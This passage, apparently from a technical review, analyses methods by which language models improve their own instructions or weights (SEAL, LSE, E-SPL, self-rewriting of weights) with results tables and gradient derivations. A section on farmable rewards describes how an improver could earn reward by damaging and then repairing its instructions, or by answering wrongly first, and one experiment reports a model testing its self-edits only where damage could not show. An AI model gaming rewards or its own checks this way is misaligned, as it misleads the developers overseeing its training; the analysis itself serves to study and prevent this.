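∇E[r] = E[r ∇log p(SE | C)] + E[∇r]

Here p(SE | C) is the probability that the model writes that self-edit. The first term makes rewarded self-edits more likely. The second would adjust the weights so that the same self-edit earns a higher reward. SEAL drops the second term and treats the reward as a fixed number, because it is not possible to differentiate through a full fine-tuning run and a yes-or-no result. Training therefore teaches the model to write better training material but does not directly make it a better starting point for fine-tuning.

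With a binary reward, self-edits with r = 0 contribute nothing to the first term, and those with r = 1 contribute exactly what ordinary fine-tuning on them would. So the outer loop samples self-edits, discards the failures and fine-tunes the model on the rest, a procedure called ReST-EM. The researchers also tried GRPO and another standard algorithm, PPO, but found training with them unstable. They scored fresh self-edits with the current model in each round, because a self-edit that helped an earlier version might not help a later one.

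### What SEAL achieved

The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B and passages from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. The model wrote a list of implications of each passage, was fine-tuned on that list, and then answered questions about the passage without seeing it. The table shows percentage accuracy after two rounds of outer-loop training, for separate updates on single passages and for one update on 200 passages.

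| Material for the update | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| The passage alone | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Passage and implications from the untrained model | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| Passage and implications from GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| Passage and implications from SEAL | 47.0 | 43.8 |

Nearly half of the usually reported rise from 33.5% to 47.0% comes from having the model write implications, even without reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning added 7.3 points for single passages and 2.8 points for 200 passages together. It is still impressive that a 7-billion-parameter model learned to write material as useful as GPT-4.1's. But the update stores facts about a passage, which is quite different from a reusable way of solving problems.

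A second experiment comes closer to strategy. It used ARC puzzles, in which a solver sees a few examples of a grid transformation and applies it to a new grid. For each puzzle, Llama 3.2 1B filled in a short form specifying which variations of the examples to train on, how fast and how long to learn, and which parts of the text to learn from. After training, 72.5% of its self-edits led to a correct answer, up from 20%. However, the test had only eight puzzles, with five self-edits each, and the researchers had chosen puzzles that the model could solve with good settings. One set of settings written by people solved all eight.

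Each self-edit took 30 to 45 seconds to score. One round of the SQuAD experiment tested 50 passages with five self-edits each and ran every test three times. The resulting 750 fine-tuning runs took about six hours on two H100 processors.

The larger obstacle is forgetting. When Zweiger and colleagues kept each update and added another for the next passage, accuracy on earlier passages gradually fell. The reward doesn't discourage this because it depends only on performance on the new passage. They suggest penalising losses on earlier tasks, which should help but would increase the compute needed for each score. An instruction file can also accumulate bad rules, but adding a new line leaves the earlier ones unchanged.

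### Letting the model write the template

In SEAL's passage experiments, people wrote the request "produce a list of implications", which the model answered to produce its training material. Cheong, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation*, let the model write both the request and the fine-tuning settings. In each round, Qwen3-8B proposed five templates and used each to write three self-edits for each of 50 passages. In one version, the model also saw an archive of the two best and two worst templates so far, with their scores.

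Without the archive, the model did about as well as SEAL's "implications" template. With it, accuracy peaked at 45.1%, below the 50.3% from the best human-written template, which simply asks for the passage to be rewritten in a few different ways. The model fell short even though the archive started with two of the best human templates.

The model's proposals quickly became similar in both versions, and showing the model the same top templates can make this worse. Cheong and colleagues suggest that the archive may need to reward novelty explicitly. The experiment also allowed only one update per self-edit, so it doesn't show whether the model could learn which kinds of update work well in sequence.

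### Rewriting weights directly

Fan, He and colleagues (2026) used no fine-tuning in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*. They gave Qwen3.5-27B its own weights, its graded answers to practice maths problems and a Python session for editing the weights. The model could run itself up to 20 times, either to compare its edited and original versions on the same problems or to inspect its internal activity. The session blocked gradients and optimisers, and the model had not been specially trained to edit weights.

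The model's main weakness was that many of its answers reached the limit of 16,384 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model writes one at a time) before they were finished. Almost all the practice answers it did finish were correct. In the most successful session, the model added 0.5 to one setting in each of 48 layers. Its rationale was that those layers would forget faster, which would keep long reasoning from getting stuck. On 490 unseen problems with eight answers each, accuracy rose from 57.2% to 63.8%. The share of answers that ran out of tokens fell from 33.6% to 26.1%, enough to account for the whole gain. The edit seems to have helped the model finish more answers, but there is little sign that it improved the reasoning itself.

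That session was one of eight. In five, the model withdrew, either because it had found no edit worth keeping or because a check on 256 reserved problems showed almost no benefit. In the remaining two, it submitted edits that gained 4.0 points and 0.5 points, and the smaller gain was not statistically significant. Each session started from the original weights, so the three edits' gains cannot be added together.

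This can go badly with smaller models in the same family. The 9-billion-parameter version mostly added random noise to its weights and tested the results only on problems it already got wrong, so the tests could not reveal any damage. After it submitted its edit, its accuracy on 200 unseen problems fell from 47.5% to zero.

A model can correctly identify a fault in its weights and still make harmful changes elsewhere. In another experiment, the researchers overwrote part of one matrix with noise in a copy of the 27B model, and the model had to repair the copy. It found the damaged matrix and capped the extreme values there, but it also capped extreme values in 19 undamaged matrices. The repaired copy scored 33.0%, up from zero. When the researchers applied only the change to the damaged matrix, the copy scored 55.0%, close to the original model's 58.5%.

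These edits are unusually readable for changes to weights. "Add 0.5 to this setting in every such layer" is one line of code, and anyone with the original values can reverse it, which Fan and colleagues compare to undoing a commit in a software project. But a reader can't tell from that line what the model will do differently, as they could from an instruction such as "never divide by x", so someone has to run the model to find out. The 490 problems all come from a mathematics dataset, so they don't measure the effect on the model's other abilities.

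### Editing instructions and weights together

A developer doesn't have to choose only one place. Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *Evolutionary System Prompt Learning can Facilitate Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, changed a model's instructions and weights in the same training run. Their method, E-SPL, keeps a population of system prompts, the standing instructions that a model reads before every problem. In each round the model attempts the same problems under several of these prompts. The attempts then serve two purposes:

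- Reinforcement learning updates the weights, comparing each attempt with the average for attempts under the same prompt. A good prompt therefore doesn't make a mediocre attempt look good.
- A frozen copy of the original model reads the attempts made under the round's best prompt, identifies mistakes and writes an edited version. Sometimes it also combines the strengths of several prompts.

Prompts are hard to compare across rounds because the weights change. A prompt that scores 60% in round 20 may be no better than one that scored 50% in round 5, since the model has improved and the problems are different. E-SPL therefore uses only the ranking of prompts within each round. It uses TrueSkill, a system for rating players of competitive games, to turn these rankings into ratings that carry over between rounds.

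The table shows success rates in percent. The first three tests covered mathematics and used DeepSeek-V3.1. BeyondAIME tests whether training on easier problems carries over to harder ones. The last test used a different model, gpt-oss-120b, which answered questions with a search engine.

| Test | Original model | Prompts only | Weights only (GRPO in mathematics) | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 48.6 | 57.3 | 56.3 | 60.6 |
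| HMMT November 2025 | 39.3 | 48.6 | 50.0 | 52.7 |
| BeyondAIME | 36.5 | 40.0 | 38.8 | 45.1 |
| Search questions | 6.6 | 34.0 | 44.2 | 48.6 |

Changing both the prompts and the weights scored highest on all four tests. The largest gain over weight training alone was on BeyondAIME, from 38.8% to 45.1%. Changing only the prompts beat weight training alone on two of the four tests, which supports starting with instructions.

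The researchers explain this by proposing that prompts and weights come to hold different kinds of knowledge. Prompts collect declarative knowledge, meaning facts and rules that a person could state, such as a useful technique for sums over pairs of numbers with no common factor. Weights learn procedural knowledge, which is the practised skill of carrying out a method. The learned prompts are consistent with this explanation. For example, the prompt for search questions sets out a workflow in which the model marks each result as verified or not and searches again if none qualifies.

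This is a hypothesis based on reading the prompts, and the scores support it only in part. If prompts and weights held largely separate knowledge, their gains should roughly add up. On BeyondAIME, the combined gain of 8.6 points exceeds the sum of the separate gains (3.5 and 2.3). On the other three tests it is clearly smaller than the sum, which suggests that prompts and weights often hold some of the same knowledge. *Select and Improve* also showed that weights can absorb a rule that is easy to state, since its small model learned when to work backwards from GRPO alone. A more direct test would run the trained weights with the original prompt, and the original weights with the trained prompts, to see which abilities come from the weights and which from the prompts.

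When knowledge ends up in a prompt, people can check it. Zhang and colleagues found mistakes in the learned prompts, including a formula that gives 12 as the largest whole number that always divides the product of four consecutive whole numbers. The right answer is 24. A mathematician could spot the formula and delete it without retraining the model.

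## Rewarding an edit by the improvement it causes

The model that edits the prompts in E-SPL never gets better at editing them. Training it requires a reward for each edit, and the change in the solver's score is the obvious candidate. In *Learning to Self-Evolve* (LSE), published in March 2026, Chen and colleagues used this reward to train a small model to write better database instructions than much larger models did. But subtracting the score from before the edit does not change the average training update, which makes it harder to say why the method worked.

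### How LSE trains an improver

The solver and the improver both start as Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with 4 billion parameters, and training changes only the improver. In the main task, text-to-SQL, the solver reads a question in English about a database and writes an SQL query that retrieves the answer. Its instructions begin as a single line telling it to return one valid query in a set format. The improver may rewrite that line, but not the description of the task or the database.

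In each round, as in the algebra example, the solver answers a small batch of problems, and the improver reads a performance summary of the marked answers and rewrites the instructions. The score of the new instructions is the solver's average accuracy on a held-out set when it uses them. The held-out set stays the same across rounds so that scores are comparable. The batch changes every round and contains only ten problems at test time, too few to show whether an edit helped.

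The improver is meant to produce high scores over many rounds. Training it directly for this goal would take a lot of compute, because every episode would need a long series of rounds. The algorithm would also have to determine which edits improved the scores. Chen and colleagues therefore limit each episode to one round, in which the improver makes one edit and receives its reward.

If every episode began from the one-line instruction, the improver would never train on the long and sometimes faulty instructions it has to repair in later rounds. So before training, the researchers ran 200 searches of 20 rounds each and kept every version of the instructions, about 4,000 in all, as starting points for training episodes. Sampling these versions at random gave a weak signal early on, so the researchers favoured those that scored far below the best one in the same search.

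Each training step used 32 starting versions and four edits of each. Four passes over 4,000 versions come to roughly 64,000 scored edits. Running 64,000 episodes of 20 rounds each would require scoring well over a million edits.

### Searching over versions of the instructions

At test time, the trained improver works for 25 rounds on one database. The simplest procedure would be to edit the latest version each time, but then every round inherits the mistakes of the one before. LSE instead keeps all versions in a tree, in which each version's children are the edits made from it. In each round it picks the version n with the highest value of

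R̄ₙ + C √(ln N / vₙ)

Here R̄ₙ is the version's held-out score, vₙ is the number of times the improver has already edited it, N is the number of rounds so far, and C sets how much weight to give to neglected versions. Suppose C is 0.1 and ten rounds have passed. A version that scores 60% and has had eight edits gets 0.60 + 0.05 = 0.65. One that scores 55% and has had one edit gets 0.55 + 0.15 = 0.70, so the search tries that one next. (The formula is undefined for a version with no edits yet. Giving such versions priority, a common convention, would always select the newest one, so the actual code presumably treats them differently.)

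On one database, about card games, an untrained improver that always edited the latest version made a series of bad edits that lowered the solver's accuracy from 56% to below 30%, and accuracy never recovered. The tree search also made bad edits there, but it went back to an earlier version. Across all five test databases, the tree search averaged 62.2%, and always editing the latest version averaged 59.8%. These averages count only the best round of each run, so they understate the harm bad edits would do to anyone using the last version.

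*Recursive Self-Evolving Agents via Held-Out Selection* (2026) compares its method with six others for evolving a model's context and similarly concludes that "unguarded evolution is unsafe". However, both of Chen and colleagues' searches used an untrained improver. A trained one may make fewer bad edits and depend less on the tree.

### Results on databases and exam questions

Chen and colleagues trained one improver on databases from the BIRD text-to-SQL collection and tested it on five other BIRD databases. They trained another on multiple-choice questions from SuperGPQA and tested it on ten subjects from MMLU-Redux, a corrected set of exam questions. The solver was always the untrained Qwen3-4B.

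They compared LSE with two established ways of improving prompts without training the model that writes them:

- GEPA has a model reflect on the solver's attempts and write a new prompt. It keeps any prompt that does best on at least some problems, even if its average is lower, so that the search doesn't narrow too early.
- *TextGrad* (2024) splits the job into two calls to a language model. One criticises the current prompt in the light of the failures, and the other rewrites the prompt to follow the criticism.

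The table shows percentage accuracy. Each figure is the average, across databases or subjects, of the best score reached during 25 rounds. This inflates the results of every method except the first.

| Who edits the instructions | BIRD | MMLU-Redux |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 57.2 | 67.6 |
| Untrained Qwen3-4B | 62.2 | 71.2 |
| Qwen3-4B with GEPA | 62.8 | 73.0 |
| Qwen3-4B with TextGrad | 63.1 | 69.1 |
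| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.5 | 72.0 |
| GPT-5 | 65.2 | 72.5 |
| Qwen3-4B trained with LSE | 67.3 | 73.3 |

On BIRD, about half of the rise from 57.2% to 67.3% comes from the search with an untrained improver, and the rest comes from training it. LSE also scored at least as high as every competing method on each of the five databases. Each database's score is based on eight answers to each of 50 problems, so the chance error in a difference between two BIRD averages is at most about 1.5 points. The 5.1-point gain from training is well above that. The 2.1-point lead over GPT-5 is less certain, and the 0.3-point lead over GEPA on MMLU-Redux is too small to separate the two methods.

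The table shows that training can make up for a large difference in size, but not how LSE compares with current models, because GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both date from 2025. GEPA and TextGrad also had only the 4B model to write their prompts, and an untrained method may be enough with a stronger model. *GEPA* (2025) reports that its method beat GRPO by 6% on average over six tasks, using up to 35 times fewer attempts. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), GEPA raised a DeepSeek model's accuracy on 500 MATH problems from 85.2% to 90.8%, although that came from a single optimisation run.

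The gains were smaller on MMLU-Redux, probably because its questions have less in common. The best instructions for one BIRD database include warnings that this version of SQL has no YEAR function and that the owner of a post may differ from its last editor. Both warnings can apply to many queries. The best instructions for anatomy are mostly a list of facts, each of which helps only if a question needs it.

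One of those facts is misleading. It says that in spinal injuries the brainstem controls breathing, "not the cervical spinal cord". An injury high in the neck can stop breathing, because the nerves to the diaphragm leave the spinal cord there. A reward that measures average accuracy on 50 questions won't remove a bad line unless one of the questions tests it.

### Using the improver with another solver

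Chen and colleagues then paired the trained BIRD improver with a solver it had never worked with, Arctic-Text2SQL-R1-7B, a larger model that its developers had already trained by reinforcement learning on BIRD. The solver's accuracy rose from 57.7% to 64.4%, so written instructions still helped a model already specialized for the task. The experiment had no untrained improver for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from training the improver. With the original solver, the search alone had already gained 5 points.

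A finished prompt often transfers to a new model less well than LSE's improver does. In *Beyond the Answer* (2026), a prompt that GEPA had optimised for DeepSeek-V3.2 did worse than a hand-written one on two other models. LSE's improver writes new instructions based on the new solver's mistakes instead of reusing the old ones.

In *Harness-R1*, Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of transfer much more widely. They trained a 9-billion-parameter improver to patch the harness of one solver, then had it write new patches for twenty other solver setups based on each setup's failures. Average success rose for all twenty, by 7.1 points overall, on three benchmarks covering online shopping, household tasks and databases.

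### Why subtracting the earlier score changes nothing on average

Chen and colleagues justify the improvement reward with two hypothetical edits. One lowers the score of a good set of instructions from 80% to 70%, and the other raises the score of a poor set from 30% to 60%. If the reward is the score after the edit, the harmful edit receives 0.7 and the helpful one receives 0.6. Subtracting the earlier score changes the rewards to −0.1 and +0.3, so the helpful edit receives the higher reward.

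But these two edits start from different instructions, so the improver never has to choose between them. Training has to teach it which edit to write from a given starting point, and all edits from that point have the same starting score.

To see this in the mathematics, let s be the current instructions and summary, e an edit, and f(e | s) the probability that the improver writes e. If R(e) is the score after the edit, the average update to the improver's weights follows the gradient

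E[R(e) ∇log f(e | s)]

Now subtract the starting score b from R(e). The update changes by the average of b ∇log f(e | s), which is

b Σₑ f(e | s) ∇log f(e | s) = b Σₑ ∇f(e | s) = b ∇(Σₑ f(e | s)) = b ∇1 = 0

The first step uses the identity f ∇log f = ∇f. The last step uses the fact that the probabilities of all possible edits add up to 1, whatever the weights are. An equal bonus for every edit therefore cancels out, because the edits can't all become more likely at once.

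The subtraction can still make individual updates vary less. Suppose the instructions score 80% and the improver is equally likely to choose a good edit that raises the score to 90% or a bad one that lowers it to 70%. A single weight controls the choice, and ∇log f is +0.5 for the good edit and −0.5 for the bad one.

| Edit the improver happened to write | Update using the later score | Update using the improvement |
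|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 | 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 |
| Bad | 0.7 × (−0.5) = −0.35 | −0.1 × (−0.5) = 0.05 |
| Average | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Rewarding the later score and rewarding the improvement favour the good edit equally on average. But when the reward is the later score alone, the improver becomes more likely to repeat the bad edit each time it writes it, and only a large sample corrects this. Rewarding the improvement makes the improver less likely to repeat the bad edit and more likely to repeat the good one.

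Researchers call a number subtracted in this way a baseline. GRPO already has one, the group's average score. (That average includes the edit being evaluated, which with four edits makes the expected update a quarter smaller but doesn't change its direction.) Chen and colleagues point out that if GRPO uses the improvement as the reward, the starting score cancels out, because it appears in both each edit's reward and the group average. LSE therefore uses the starting score as its baseline instead of the group average.

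The proof assumes that the current improver wrote the edits. When training reuses edits from an older version, the choice of baseline can affect the average result too, as *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) explains. LSE trains on edits from the current improver, so the proof applies.

### What could explain the better result?

Chen and colleagues trained another improver with GRPO's advantage and kept everything else the same. It reached 63.0% on BIRD, compared with 67.3% for LSE and 62.2% without training. Training therefore added 0.8 points with GRPO's advantage and 5.1 with LSE's, although this choice should make no difference on average. The experiment doesn't show why, so the explanations below are inferences.

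Chen and colleagues suggest that LSE's signal is less noisy because subtracting the starting score removes differences in difficulty between starting points. Subtracting the group average also removes these differences, and the starting score can add noise of its own. If bad luck made the starting score 5 points too low, all four edits would look 5 points better than they are. GRPO avoids this error because it compares the edits only with one another. LSE may be especially prone to this error because some versions that scored low in the earlier searches were merely unlucky.

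A more convincing candidate is GRPO's division by the spread of the group's scores. Take two groups of edits, both made from instructions that score 60%:

| Scores after the four edits | GRPO advantages | LSE advantages |
|---|---|---|
| 59, 60, 60, 61 | −1.41, 0, 0, +1.41 | −0.01, 0, 0, +0.01 |
| 40, 60, 60, 80 | −1.41, 0, 0, +1.41 | −0.20, 0, 0, +0.20 |

The differences in the first group could easily be chance, yet GRPO gives them as much weight as the large differences in the second. LSE gives them a twentieth of the weight. If many groups of edits are nearly tied, much of what GRPO trains on would be noise.

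Work on ordinary right-or-wrong rewards has found related distortions. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), the division gives extra weight to very easy and very hard problems, and the Dr. GRPO variant avoids this by omitting the division. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that GRPO's advantages also have a bias that the division does not remove. Neither result covers rewards that are average accuracies, so both support the explanation only indirectly.

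Shao and colleagues used the division successfully, so it doesn't always ruin training. They first taught their improver to imitate patches from GPT-5.5, which raised the original solver's success rate from 44.3% to 46.4%. GRPO with the division then raised it to 53.6%. They sampled eight patches per group instead of four, and their starting improver already wrote mostly usable patches. Either difference may have helped.

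A baseline can also affect the course of training without changing the average update. In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) compared equally noisy baselines on simple choice problems. With a low baseline, almost any choice the program tried earned a positive advantage, so it committed early and sometimes got stuck on a poor option, while a high baseline kept it exploring. LSE's baseline is low whenever most edits help, so this effect would probably hurt LSE, if it carries over to language models at all. In the setting analysed in *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023), a baseline helps mainly by making updates less aggressive. This fits LSE better, because its updates are much gentler when edits are nearly tied.

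The gap could also be partly luck, since Chen and colleagues report only one result for each version. Estimates of how much training runs vary differ a great deal:

- In *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026), three nearly identical reinforcement learning runs had average scores with a standard deviation of 0.8 to 1.0 points. With that much variation, a 4.3-point gap between two runs would be about three standard deviations, so luck would be an unlikely explanation.
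- In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), three fine-tuning runs that differed only in their random seed varied more than the effect of any change to the data or method. With a standard deviation of 2.5 points per run, for example, a 4.3-point gap would be unremarkable.
- *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points just from repeating the test of a finished model, with the worst cases on sets of 30 or 40 problems. Chen and colleagues' eight answers per problem and five databases reduce this kind of noise, but not the variation between training runs.

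The division by spread seems the most likely single cause, though luck may also have contributed. Running LSE, GRPO and GRPO without the division several times each would largely settle this. Until then, the ablation is good evidence that LSE's recipe worked in this experiment, but weak evidence that it worked because it rewarded improvement.

### Adding up improvements over several rounds

With only one round, the improvement and the later score favour the same edits. Over several rounds, the choice of reward starts to matter. If R₀ is the starting score and Rₜ the score after round t, the improvements over T rounds add up to

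(R₁ − R₀) + (R₂ − R₁) + … + (R_T − R_{T−1}) = R_T − R₀

The improvements from all rounds add up to the last score minus the first, because every score in between is added once and subtracted once. Suppose one improver raises the solver's score from 50 to 70 in the first round and keeps it there, while another leaves it at 50 for a round and then raises it to 70. Both earn a total reward of 20. If the reward were the sum of the scores, the first would earn 50 + 70 + 70 = 190 and the second 50 + 50 + 70 = 170.

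Chen and colleagues start with the sum of scores as their objective, then cut training to one round. The sum suits a solver that does useful work throughout, because the first improver's users get an extra round at 70%. If people will use only the final instructions, both improvers should get the same reward. A developer who wants something in between can discount later rewards. With a 10% discount per round, the late improvement is worth 18 points instead of 20.

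### Rewards that a model can farm

It may seem harmless to reward gains and simply ignore losses, especially if the developer wants to encourage bold edits. Over several rounds, this lets the improver collect rewards for undoing its own damage:

| Round | Score | Signed improvement | Gains only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 | – | – |
| 1 | 40 | −20 | 0 |
| 2 | 60 | +20 | 20 |
| 3 | 40 | −20 | 0 |
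| 4 | 60 | +20 | 20 |
| Total | | 0 | 40 |

The instructions end up the same as they started, yet the improver earns 40 points. An improver that steadily raised the score from 60 to 80 would earn only 20.

The same thing happened in an early experiment with a simulated bicycle, described in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998). The researchers rewarded their program for riding towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) recounts that the program rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

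Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced such failures to a general cause. They assigned each situation a number, called its potential, and proved that adding the change in potential to a task's reward never changes the best policy. Without more knowledge of the task, any other kind of bonus might change it. A signed improvement is the change in potential when the potential is the solver's score, so a loop that returns to the same score receives no net reward. The theorem concerns bonuses added to an existing reward, whereas in LSE the improvement is the whole reward and favours whatever ends with the highest score.

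Even a signed improvement can be exploited if the model controls the starting score. SCoRe's bonus for improving on a first answer is α times the change in the mark. With r₁ and r₂ as the marks for the two attempts, the total reward is

r₁ + r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁) = (1 − α)r₁ + (1 + α)r₂

Kumar and colleagues recommend setting α above 1, which makes the factor in front of r₁ negative. At α = 2, two right answers earn 2 points, while a wrong answer followed by a right one earns 3. If the algorithm credits the first attempt with the whole total, the reward favors getting that attempt wrong. There is no sign that the model learned to do this, as first attempts were 60.0% accurate with and without the bonus. The bonus also raised the gain from revising from 2.6 to 4.4 percentage points. LSE removes the incentive to get the first attempt wrong because its starting score is fixed before the improver acts.

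Signed rewards can also encourage the improver to do nothing. Shao and colleagues give zero reward to a patch that is invalid or has no effect, and a negative reward to a working patch that lowers the solver's score. If seven patches in a group lower the score and the eighth doesn't run, GRPO makes the broken patch more likely. Scoring broken patches below zero would avoid this, at the risk of teaching the improver to prefer small, safe patches.

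### Why one-round training does not reward farming

In LSE's training, each episode ends after one edit. An edit that lowers the score from 60 to 40 receives a reward of −20. If a later episode starts from the damaged instructions and repairs them, only the repair earns the reward, so training never reinforces the harmful edit for creating an opportunity for repair.

The same protection applies to one-round methods that count only gains, such as SEAL and, on tasks with graded scores, ExIt. A model could farm their rewards if training credited a whole sequence of edits with the total.

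Training can also span several rounds without sharing credit between them. Vishe, Surana and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-R1*, trained an improver to revise a written skill for a single task over several rounds. For each attempt i in round g, the advantage is

(rᵢ − r̄_g) + λ(r̄_g − r̄_{g−1})

where rᵢ is the attempt's reward, r̄_g is the round's average and λ sets the weight of the improvement. A revision that lowers the average gets a penalty, and a recovery in the next round doesn't cancel it. All attempts in a round use the same skill, so the first term adds up to zero across them. Apart from the effects of GRPO's cap on updates, the improver therefore learns only from the improvement term.

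With the trained improver, the solver scored 41.8% on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks that need documents, web pages and other tools. Ordinary GRPO scored 29.7%, but it lacked both the improvement term and the repeated rounds, so that comparison doesn't isolate the term's effect. An untrained improver with the same rounds scored 30.9%, so training the improver added about 11 points.

Judging each edit only by its own round also gives the improver no reward for making later edits easier. Suppose the improver merges twenty overlapping rules into five clear ones. The solver's score may not change, but the next edit becomes much easier to get right.

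## Choosing training tasks so that the model learns to learn

An improver can earn a high reward without using the solver's record. Suppose every training episode uses algebra problems, and the solver nearly always divides by x and fails to check its answers. The improver tries many edits, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Eventually it may write "Factor, never divide by x, and check each answer" every time, whatever the record contains. This still raises the solver's score on new algebra problems, so testing on held-out algebra problems won't reveal that the improver ignores the record. The improver also writes the same instructions for geometry problems, where they are useless.

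### Memorising instead of adapting

Researchers ran into this problem earlier in meta-learning, which trains a model on many tasks so that it can pick up a new one from a few examples. *Meta-Learning without Memorization* (Yin, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a network that must work out an object's rotation from a picture. Each object has its own zero position, so the network first sees a few pictures of the object with the rotation marked. If training covers only a few objects, the network can memorise their zero positions and ignore the marked pictures. It then does well on new pictures of those objects but fails on new objects.

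In the complete form of this failure, the model's output doesn't depend on the examples at all. For an improver with current instructions c and record S, the equivalent is

f(e | c, S) = f(e | c)

which means that the probability of each edit e is the same whatever the record contains. A developer can test for this by giving the improver a record from a different kind of task. If its edits help the solver as much as before, it was not using the record.

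One remedy is to train on mutually exclusive tasks, which *Meta-Learning Requires Meta-Augmentation* (2020) defines as tasks that a single model cannot solve all at once. In image classification, researchers shuffle the labels for each task, so the network has to use the examples to work out what each label means. Databases already have some of this variety. The LSE instructions that warn against confusing a post's owner with its last editor don't help with a database of racing results. But the warning that this version of SQL has no YEAR function applies to every database in the collection, so an improver could memorise it.

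Memorisation probably explains one result from Mittal, Castellani and colleagues (2026), in *LatentGym*. They trained Qwen3-8B on sequences of ten short games that share a hidden rule. The model writes no instructions, but it can learn from the earlier games, which stay in its context. In one game it sees 20 scores one at a time and has to stop at the highest. Each training sequence of this game used one of three rules: the highest score always came first, always came at position 2, or was the only one above 0.6.

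Under these rules, the model's total reward over ten games rose from 4.58 to 7.60 out of a possible 10, but a copy trained on single games, with no earlier games to learn from, reached 7.07. Under a new rule, in which the scores rose steadily and so the last was always the highest, the model scored 4.31, no better than the untrained model's 4.33. Results were better in other games, such as a number-guessing game with an unseen rule, where training on sequences gave 6.11, compared with 4.03 for training on single games and 2.82 for no training.

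### Splitting by task type

To measure whether an improver adapts, a developer must exclude whole types of task from training, as well as individual problems. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, trained models on five games, including Minesweeper and Blackjack, and tested them on two others, Maze and Mastermind. They point out that testing on the training games could not distinguish learning from memorisation.

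Shalev, Ding and Jamnik (2026), in *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience*, applied the same kind of split to an improver that writes instructions. Their study, published in May 2026, calls the procedure In-context Training and uses two collections of text-based games:

- In ALFWorld, the solver controls a robot in a house. The training tasks involve moving an object, examining it under a lamp, cleaning it or heating it. The test tasks involve cooling an object or moving two objects.
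- In MiniHack, the solver explores small dungeon rooms. The training tasks involve reaching a goal, eating something, wielding a weapon or wearing armour. The test tasks involve crossing a dark room, or reading, putting on or zapping an item.

The solver and the improver both start as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the solver's weights stay fixed. In each round, the solver makes one attempt at each of three or five tasks of the same type. The improver reads the full record of these attempts and rewrites the solver's system prompt. The solver then uses the new prompt on a fixed validation set, to score the prompt, and on a new batch of tasks, to produce the next record. After ten rounds, the procedure selects the prompt with the highest score. Each round edits the latest prompt, without LSE's tree search.

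The researchers collected starting points for training by running this loop 128 times with an untrained improver, for four rounds each time. This gave them 512 prompts, each with the record of a batch. During training, the improver writes eight new prompts from each starting point, and GRPO compares their rewards.

### Replaying the previous batch

The reward for a new prompt is the solver's average success when it retries the previous batch of tasks. If the solver failed to cool a potato because it never looked for the fridge, the replay shows whether the new prompt corrects this. Shalev and colleagues argue that the improver's immediate task is to correct the failures in the record, even though the aim is to do better on future tasks. Replay probably also makes the reward less noisy, because a fresh batch of three tasks might not include the situation that the edit addresses.

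Replay has the disadvantage of rewarding notes about particular tasks. A note such as "The potato is in cabinet 3" could raise the score on the old batch and mislead the solver on other tasks. The improver is instructed to write a prompt that will help with future tasks, but the reward doesn't measure whether it does. *RLPE* (Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar, 2026) has the same risk because it scores each prompt on the ten problems that the improver has just read.

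Replay doesn't reduce the number of solver episodes either, since five old tasks take as many as five fresh ones. A developer could score prompts on a mixture of old and fresh tasks, or train two improvers, one with each kind of reward, and compare them on unseen tasks.

### Results on unseen task types

The table shows success rates in percent on the validation tasks. For the improvers, each figure is the winning prompt's score, averaged over ten runs. The ± figures are standard deviations between runs.

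| Task type | Starting prompt | Untrained, batches of 3 | Trained, batches of 3 | Untrained, batches of 5 | Trained, batches of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cool and Place | 13.3 ± 4.3 | 42.4 ± 10.9 | 49.2 ± 10.1 | 38.8 ± 12.0 | 48.0 ± 15.0 |
| Pick Two | 27.7 ± 6.5 | 34.6 ± 5.6 | 42.5 ± 7.2 | 28.3 ± 6.1 | 41.2 ± 7.6 |
| Dark | 35.0 ± 7.2 | 48.4 ± 5.8 | 51.9 ± 4.0 | 42.8 ± 9.7 | 48.1 ± 3.5 |
| Read | 29.1 ± 6.4 | 34.7 ± 4.1 | 38.4 ± 5.4 | 32.2 ± 5.9 | 40.0 ± 5.4 |
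| PutOn | 24.8 ± 5.2 | 26.6 ± 9.0 | 30.0 ± 4.7 | 22.8 ± 10.0 | 34.1 ± 2.2 |
| Zap | 10.4 ± 5.8 | 18.8 ± 5.6 | 14.1 ± 3.5 | 23.1 ± 7.9 | 27.8 ± 4.5 |

The trained improver did better in eleven of the twelve comparisons. The exception was Zap, the hardest task type, with batches of three. Shalev and colleagues suggest that Zap may need larger batches.

Several of the leads are small relative to the variation. On Cool and Place with batches of three, the 6.8-point lead is only about 1.4 standard errors, so it could easily be chance. The leads on Pick Two at both batch sizes, and on Read and PutOn with batches of five, are all above 2.5 standard errors. The standard errors cover variation between runs of the loop but not between training runs.

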